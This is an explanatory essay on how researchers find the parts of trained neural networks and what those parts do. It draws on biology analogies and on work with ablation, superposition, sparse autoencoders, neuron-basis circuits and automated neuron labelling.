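Biologists have tested their own methods on machines whose workings they already knew. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, on which about 10,000 papers were being published a year, and was puzzled that understanding seemed to decline as facts accumulated. He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he looked for it by imagining biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway.

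His biologists obtain a large supply of identical radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage matters. One of them finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds a graphite object that matters just as much in some radios, where the first object does not matter at all. After much argument, a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs. An engineer would have recognised the objects as antennas and the switch as the selector between them.

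By the end, the biologists have a full catalogue of parts, connections and effects of removal. They can use it to replace a component that has visibly burnt out, but they cannot repair a radio whose adjustable components are out of tune, because those components look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik thought that engineers succeed because they have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, and an engineer can find familiar modules in it, such as an amplifier. He wanted a similar language for biology, and rejected the objection that cells are too complex for it. He argued that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and that things look complex partly because people do not understand them.

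A neural network's weights already provide the quantitative description that Lazebnik wanted, since they specify every connection exactly. But researchers lack the ability to recognize what part of a network does, as an engineer can recognize an amplifier in a circuit diagram. A formal description therefore helps less than his essay suggests, at least without known modules to look for.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the thought experiment on a real processor, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Other researchers had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the chip through a microscope, and reconstructed all 3,510 of its main transistors and the connections between them. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games.

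People understand this chip thoroughly. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then reads the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in the chip's registers. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this explanation.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours. They disabled the processor's transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the processor could still draw each game's first picture.

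| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist with results like these might claim to have discovered "Donkey Kong transistors". Each transistor helps with some simple operation such as addition. Suppose one helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. Disabling it would stop only games that need that carry before their first picture, and these might include games other than Donkey Kong. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter may still be needed later in a game, because the test ended at the first picture.

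The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness, as a neuron in the visual system might, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the transistors they examined had a direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over a region of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical analysis of how regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. These included the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but they revealed very little about how the chip processes information.

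Jonas and Kording had almost every advantage an experimenter could want, since the chip is deterministic and they could record or alter anything in it. Their limited success counts against the idea that complete access is enough for understanding. They suggest it would have helped to have control over which instructions the chip was executing during each test, methods for finding structure at several levels, and better theories. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

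Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and their study does not show how far a team could have got by letting each result guide the next experiment. Interpretability researchers can also do some things that Jonas and Kording could not, such as writing pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, which isolates one computation much better than starting a whole game does. But they still risk mistaking a component's function whenever they name it after the task that its removal impaired. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene regulation in single cells, describes its field as being in much the same position as neuroscience, with a lot of data but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

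### Inferring wiring from data

Nobody can breed a double mutant for every pair of genes in a cell, so many biologists instead measure the activity of all the genes under many conditions and use an algorithm to infer which genes control which. A project called DREAM, which *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* dates to 2006, organises competitions to test how well this works. Nobody knows for certain which genes really control which in a real cell. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* explains that the organisers sometimes use simulated data for this reason, since it is less realistic but provides a correct answer to score against.

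In the largest comparison, *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, Marbach, Costello and colleagues scored 35 methods on *E. coli*, yeast and a simulated network. No method was best on all three, and nearly all did worse on yeast. They also averaged the rankings from all the teams. The average had by far the best overall score, coming first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Averaging worked better when the methods were of different kinds, since methods of the same kind tend to predict the same links.

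The methods also traded one type of error for another. If X controls Y and Y controls Z, the activities of X and Z will rise and fall together even without a direct link. Methods that look for genes with related activity therefore tend to add a false link from X to Z. Other methods, which accept a link only if it contributes something independent, tend to miss the real link from X to Z in a feed-forward loop, where X controls Z both directly and through Y. Knockout data made it easier to tell which of two transcription factors controls the other.

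Marbach and colleagues then tested 53 previously unreported links predicted in *E. coli*. For each, they used a chemical to activate the transcription factor and checked whether the target gene responded. They repeated the test in bacteria that lacked the factor, where the response should disappear. Twenty-three predictions passed. The success rate varied widely between factors. Ten of 12 predictions passed for a factor involved in a basic process that many conditions affect, but none passed for a factor that controls the digestion of the sugar rhamnose. The original data included no condition that tested the use of rhamnose.

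*Network topology and parameter estimation* reports another DREAM competition, in which teams had to find three missing links in a model and could spend credits on simulated experiments. No team found more than one of the links.

The weights of a neural network contain its wiring, but researchers still have to infer which connections matter for a given behaviour, usually from a limited set of prompts. A component that none of the prompts requires will look irrelevant, much as the rhamnose links were invisible in the bacterial data. The competitions are also a reason for caution when two similar methods agree, since the methods may share a bias.

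### When the rest of the system adjusts

A removal experiment measures how a system behaves without a part, which may differ from what the part was doing. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed how large the difference can be. They injected a drug that silences neurons into Nif, a region of the zebra finch's brain. The birds still sang, usually within 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into something like the babbling of young birds. Other birds, whose Nif was permanently destroyed, first sang again two days later. Their song was already close to normal, so they had not relearned it through practice. The drug experiment alone would have looked like strong evidence that Nif helps to produce the song.

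The explanation lay in a second region, HVC, which is essential for song and receives excitation from Nif. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and then recovered over the following hours. HVC's activity during song took a few days to return to its old pattern. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability were enough to produce such a recovery. The silencing experiment overstated Nif's role because it disrupted HVC before HVC could adapt. Likewise, in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, silencing part of the motor cortex ruined performance, although rats could perform the movement after permanent damage to the same area.

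An ablation in a network is more like the injection than the permanent damage, because the weights stay the same and later layers cannot readjust. It can therefore mislead in the same way. Suppose a component outputs c = 5 on every input, and a later neuron computes s + c − 5, replacing negative totals with zero, where s is a signal between 0 and 5 from elsewhere. Normally the neuron outputs s. If c is set to zero, the neuron outputs 0 whatever s is, so the component appears essential even though it carries no information about the input. Replacing the component's output with its average, 5, would avoid the mistake.

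Ablation can also understate what a component does. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they removed an attention layer from a language model, later layers made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found similar self-repair in 2024 after removing single attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the songbird results and notes that the amount of repair varies from input to input. Unlike the birds' recovery, the model's self-repair happens within a single run.

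Part of it can come from the step that rescales the residual stream. Suppose, for simplicity, that this step divides the list by its length (the square root of the sum of the squares), and that the first slot holds the score for the right answer. If the list is (8, 6), its length is 10 and the rescaled score is 0.8. One attention head contributed (5, 2) to the list, so it seems to account for 0.5 of that score. Without the head, the list is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so the rescaled score is 0.6. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.2 rather than 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

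Biologists often detect backups by removing two parts at once. For example, two areas of the primate brain can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, a review of such experiments, permanent loss of either area causes only a temporary deficit, while loss of both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice, in which activity that prepares a movement recovers after researchers briefly silence one side of the cortex but not after they silence both. The same experiment works on a network, but there are many pairs to try. On the 6502 chip, removing every pair of parts would have taken about 6.2 million runs per game, compared with 3,510 for removing one part at a time.

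A system can also recover its behaviour without recovering its original mechanism. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the brain region HVC. The song was severely degraded for one to three months and then returned nearly to its original form, but some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal. Similarly, if developers remove a component from a network and retrain the network until its scores recover, it may be doing the task in a new way.

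If disabling a part has no effect, the part may still have been in use. A large effect does not prove that the part does the job in question, because later parts may just need its usual output to work.

### Whether the parts are separable

Kästner and Crook think that researchers should nevertheless study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They recommend combining strategies that have worked together in the life sciences: splitting a behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts responsible for each, intervening on those parts, and trying to rebuild the mechanism. They emphasize using these strategies together so that each result guides the next experiment, which the naive tests on the 6502 chip did not do.

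The main example is the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1. Certain neurons seemed to detect curves, judging by the images that strongly activated them, but they might have been responding to particular curved objects. The researchers therefore showed them artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons responded regardless. The researchers then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, following their explanation of the originals, and the new detectors responded to images in much the same way. This goes further than restoring a gene, because it tested the researchers' own account of the mechanism.

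Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that biology is a poor model to follow because nobody yet understands how the brain works. They reply that networks are easier to study, because researchers have complete access to them and can design new ones that are easier to analyse. Complete access was not enough on the 6502 chip. Designing networks for analysis is more promising, though these networks may perform less well.

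Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, makes a more basic objection to taking complex systems apart. Reverse engineering assumes that a system has what the economist Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. An investigator can therefore study the parts separately and then combine the results. Schierwagen denies that brains are nearly decomposable. He cites the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that when parts have evolved together, it may be unclear what the parts are. One function may be spread over many structures, and one structure may serve several functions. Different internal organisations can also produce the same behaviour, as the counting and comparing networks did. As evidence,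 Schierwagen cites the failure of a long search for a standard circuit repeated throughout the cortex.

Schierwagen's strongest claim comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. On Rosen's definition, no algorithm can fully describe a complex system, and taking such a system apart destroys what made it complex. Schierwagen concludes that reverse engineering the brain must fail. Even if this argument holds for brains, it does not apply to trained networks, because a network is an algorithm and its weights describe it completely. His point about behaviour is also much weaker when researchers can look inside the system.

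Levins's point is harder to dismiss, since training adjusts all of a network's parts together. Kästner and Crook answer that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that the useful parts need not be the neurons or layers that developers defined. They add that the only way to find out how far a given network can be decomposed is to try. Removal experiments offer a rough test. If two parts contribute independently to a score, the effect of removing both should equal the sum of the effects of removing each. Self-repair shows that the effects often do not add up this way in language models, so near-decomposability is at best an approximation for them. It may still be a good approximation for some behaviours, as the curve detectors suggest.

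Common ancestry gives biologists an advantage that interpretability researchers mostly lack. Worms and humans inherited some of the same genes, so what biologists learn about a gene in one species gives them a good guess about its counterpart in the other. The order of genes in the worm's pathway did not reveal what the *ced-3* protein physically does, but biologists worked it out when they found that its sequence resembles that of a human enzyme that cuts up other proteins. Similarly, *ced-9* resembles *BCL2*, a human gene that keeps cells alive and can partly replace *ced-9* in worms.

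Two networks trained separately have no common ancestor, although a model and the versions developers later train from it do. To apply findings from one separately trained network to another, researchers must rely instead on similar training producing similar solutions. Kästner and Crook think this likely for systems that perform difficult tasks efficiently, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. A finding from one network may therefore suggest which algorithm to look for in another without showing which components carry it out.

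## What are the parts of a trained network?

An experimenter who wants to disable a part of a system must first decide what counts as a part. Biologists can start with genes and cells. In a network, the obvious candidates are neurons and attention heads, but each may serve several functions. Some researchers therefore look for directions among the activations, train a second network whose units are easier to interpret, or split up the weights. Hu and colleagues regard neurons, features and circuits as compatible descriptions at different scales. The choice of unit still matters, because if a unit has no short, accurate description, any explanation that mentions it will be long or wrong.

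### Neurons with several jobs

Olah and colleagues began with the neurons of InceptionV1 and found many, such as the curve detectors, that had one recognisable job. Others seemed to have several, and the best-known example responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A researcher can't tell what the network has detected just from seeing that such a neuron is active.

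A neuron can seem polysemantic for several reasons. The researcher may have missed what the inputs share, or the network may store its variables in combinations, like the program that kept the sum and difference of a rectangle's sides. A neuron that held the sum would respond to both wide and tall rectangles, even if the network had room to store width and height separately. The superposition hypothesis is the more specific claim that the network has more features than neurons, so some features have to overlap.

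### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in very small networks. Their model receives a list of feature strengths x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = R(Wᵀh + b)

R replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by it measures how far h points in each feature's direction. The constants b let the network correct for a steady error.

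Suppose there are three features and h has only two slots. The network can spread the features' directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To find the overlap between two directions, multiply them slot by slot and add the results. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so when the first feature is present at strength 1, the other two appear to be present at strength −0.5. This false signal is called interference. With b set to zero, the network recovers the following:

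| Features present | Stored list h | Before R | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

R removes all the interference when only one feature is present. When two are present, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Both slots of h are polysemantic, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

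Whether the overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. Exactly two are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), which produces a total squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, which produces an error of 3. The average error is therefore 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network without superposition could give two features a slot each and always guess p for the third, for an average error of p − p². Overlapping produces the smaller average error when p is below one third. At p = 0.5, its error is 0.56, against 0.25 without overlap. At p = 0.01, its error is about 65 times smaller, because two features hardly ever occur together.

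The trained networks behaved much like this. Elhage and colleagues gave some features more weight in the error than others. With 20 features and five slots, the model without R always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with R did the same when features were common, but as they became rarer it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Large networks have far more room for this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but not how much of it there is in a real network, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their results generalise.

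### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, the natural parts of a network are directions, and researchers have to find them without knowing how many there are. Their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes a list of activations h and computes

f = R(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

The list f is longer than h, with one entry for each candidate feature. The autoencoder first subtracts b, which serves as a baseline. Each row of E then measures how far the remainder points in one direction, and c sets how strong a signal has to be before the feature counts as present. Each column of D is the direction that a feature stands for. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its entry in f. In the standard version, training on a large collection of recorded activations minimises

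|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity in f, with strength λ. The columns of D have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the entries of f smaller.

The three-feature network shows why the penalty is necessary. Its directions add up to zero, so the list (1, 0) equals the first direction alone and also twice the first plus the second plus the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for one and 4λ for the other, so training favors the one that uses a single feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate every feature it finds. With λ at 0.1, for example, the total loss is lowest when the first entry is 0.95 instead of 1. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed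 number of the largest entries and dropping the penalty.

Other faults affect what the features mean. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, such as "dog" into breeds, and nothing in the loss determines which set of features is right. A specific feature can also absorb a general one. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1. A mention of a dog activates both, for a penalty of 2λ. If the autoencoder instead learns a "dog" direction halfway between them, it can reconstruct the same activations with one entry of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then does not activate when the animal is a dog, and a researcher who relies on its label will be misled.

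Barez and colleagues also point out that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem is perhaps the most awkward, since a list of features that depends on the autoencoder's starting point can hardly be a list of the network's own parts. Chris Potts of Stanford University collects further complaints in *Methodological disaster zone*, including that training an SAE is more art than science and that SAEs do worse than simple methods on the AxBench benchmark.

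Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct may contain features it didn't find.

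### Transcoders and pieces of the weights

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder has the same form, but researchers train it to predict a neuron layer's output from that layer's input. The loss penalises prediction error and, as in an SAE, unit activity. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, so the dot product of the direction one unit writes to and the direction a later unit reads from gives the strength of the direct connection between them. Researchers draw attribution graphs using cross-layer transcoders, in which a unit can write to the outputs of several later layers.

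A transcoder may match a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. For example, if the counting network from the first section lacked its irrelevant third neuron, a transcoder trained on the four normal inputs could instead learn the comparing network's two units, which compute a − b and b − a, and match the output exactly. The penalty would even favour this, because when both sensors fire, the comparing units are silent while both of the original neurons are active. The transcoder would then predict the wrong answer for the faulty sensor that returns 2.

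Weight decomposition avoids some of this risk by splitting up the network's own weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. For the three-feature network, the obvious solution is three pieces, each of which keeps one of the three columns of the table W and sets the others to zero. On an input that contains only the first feature, removing the other two pieces changes nothing. There are three pieces even though h has only two slots, so the method can cope with superposition.

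Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the search more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each table of weights into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For each input, the method estimates how much each piece matters, then weakens the pieces that seem unimportant by random amounts. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong and training corrects it. Both papers tested the idea on toy networks with known answers, which is much weaker evidence than success on a language model would be. Another approach to the same problem is to train networks with few connections from the start, in the hope that their neurons will be readable without these tools.

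### The case for returning to neurons

SAEs became popular partly because they seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this comparison was unfair. A neuron layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by output weights and adds the results to the residual stream. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the entries of that output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead compared SAE features with the activations themselves.

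They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Some sentences had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions by the gradient of the difference between the two verbs' logits. They chose the highest-scoring neurons using 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 new pairs, they set every other neuron to its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also set only the chosen neurons to their average activations, to see whether the preference disappeared.

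Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of calculating gradients closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features, and about 200 neurons were then enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. The better method also needed one backward pass instead of ten.

The second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to select 23 of them and sort these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for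 every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state.

If these results hold more widely, researchers can find the causes of a behaviour without training an SAE or accepting its errors. The results do not show that each neuron has only one function, because these tests would not reveal whether a neuron that is decisive for agreement does something unrelated in other sentences. The 23 neurons are also easier to interpret than all 257 would have been, because people chose them for their meaningful descriptions.

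The circuit for a task may also change size during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows agreement in Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from training. It counts the neurons needed for half of the causal effect at the subject of the sentence. The count generally fell, even after the models had learned the task. In one model with about a billion parameters, however, it fell from 42 to 21 and then rose to 41, and the larger group still included 20 of the 21 neurons.

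Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They recorded which neurons mattered to Llama 3.1 8B's next word on ten million prompts, then looked for sets that often mattered together. One set of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 42 percentage points on average. Removing the other neurons in the same six layers, about 86,000 of them, except for four that matter on many prompts, changed it by only 8 points. None of the six was essential on its own, because the others could make up for its removal.

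Reusable groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Many of the reusable groups handle common phrases, formatting or single words. Shilov and colleagues do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit, because their method studies only the final position of each prompt and may miss groups.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that some neurons look polysemantic because researchers study only what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. It contributes "John" to both answers, since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still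 have different uses on different occasions, so this finding removes only part of the difficulty.

### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. He had helped write *Zoom In*, the article that introduced many readers to polysemantic neurons, and he now says that he and others misread the main examples.

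The central example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of no published one. If he is right, the best-known example from a real network no longer supports the hypothesis, though the toy networks still show that superposition is possible.

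Cammarata's other evidence from InceptionV1 comes from retraining the network, whose last layer originally had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training images the same but added architectural improvements that researchers have since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. He did not find more unrelated things sharing a neuron in the smaller networks, which superposition would lead one to expect.

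If other people agree with Cammarata about which neurons are easy to interpret, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main problem in InceptionV1, but it doesn't show this for other networks. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey and colleagues (2025) studied AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than neurons. There are never more principal components than neurons, so superposition isn't needed to explain this, but the result is evidence that neurons aren't the best parts to divide that network into.

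For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. According to the essay, raters in the earlier *Towards Monosemanticity* study could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, and a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer architectures may both have contributed to the difference between those results and his estimates.

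The percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold gives it more jobs. Similar idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Cammarata says the number should be only a rough guide, and that he kept it because early readers wanted one.

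He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined two unrelated things. If this pattern is general, researchers can trace how a neuron came to detect its particular set of features, whereas superposition could have combined almost any set. But people easily find links between two things after the fact, so watching a neuron grow step by step is much stronger evidence than noticing a resemblance in the finished network.

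The essay received a lot of attention. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Potts called it hardly more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. "Hunch" is less fair to the retraining experiment, but it seems fair for the language-model figures at that point, since Cammarata had called them preliminary and had not yet published the technical work behind them.

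In a companion paper published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design. In this design, each neuron layer consists of many blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the earlier components that caused them and the later components that used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one far more important than the rest.

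Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. A model that read only the description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token, its estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The 95% result is the weakest evidence, because random text is easy to rule out. The 73% result is stronger, because a vague description would not be enough to restore the network's predictions. If the results hold for other models, short descriptions capture most of what neurons do when they are strongly active. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

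*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply from the end of November, tested whether the first of these findings holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Within each family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times as high.

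| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the reply, inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire studied.

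These measurements are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. If both are right, each neuron in a large model may be easy to describe, but a nearly complete account of a single token would still involve hundreds of thousands of them. What that account leaves out could also matter, because a small rise in loss can represent a lot of lost ability, as Bushnaq pointed out about autoencoders.

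Another criticism concerns the texts behind the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and argues that an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before. testingthewaters suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A neuron's description can only cover the uses that appear in the sample. For example, one neuron in the companion paper is mainly about Colorado but occasionally has a separate use connected with tornadoes, and a smaller or narrower collection of text might never have shown that second use.

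## How do researchers find out what a part does?

To explain a part of a network, whether a neuron, a feature or an attention head, researchers usually start with a guess based on examples. They then run experiments to test whether the network uses the part as they guessed and to find which other parts it works with.

### Describing a part from examples

A researcher forms a first guess about what a part does by running the network on a large collection of text and reading the passages where the part is most active. The researcher can also use the weights to measure how strongly the part promotes a given word, by taking the dot product of the direction the part writes to the residual stream and the direction that raises the word's logit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that features in early layers were easy to label from the words that activate them and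 features in late layers from the words they promote, while features in the middle layers took more work.

A model can have millions of features, so researchers often have language models write the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a way of scoring them in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It was then given only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the true ones t:

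r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here Σ means a sum over tokens, and p̄ and t̄ are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the description is "hot drinks" and the passage is "She drank tea before work":

| | She | drank | tea | before | work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
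| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| One neuron | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Another neuron | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.61 |

The second neuron scores lower because the description misses its response to "work".

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. The low scores were partly due to GPT-4's limitations, since more capable models wrote better descriptions and people did better than GPT-4.

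High scores can also mislead. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often write and score descriptions using the passages that activate a feature most. This favours specific descriptions that miss the feature's weaker activations, although descriptions based on a broader sample can be too vague. They proposed tests that need less compute and measure how well a description sorts examples. In one, a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In another, it judges whether the words marked in each passage are the ones that activate the feature. The description "American football" might pass the first test for a feature that responds only to the phrase "tight end", but it should fail the second.

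Even careful labelling from examples can produce wrong labels. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic features against every sum of two numbers below 100, and found many mistakes. They had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature responds to 36 + 59 but not to 32 + 53, though both sums end in 5.

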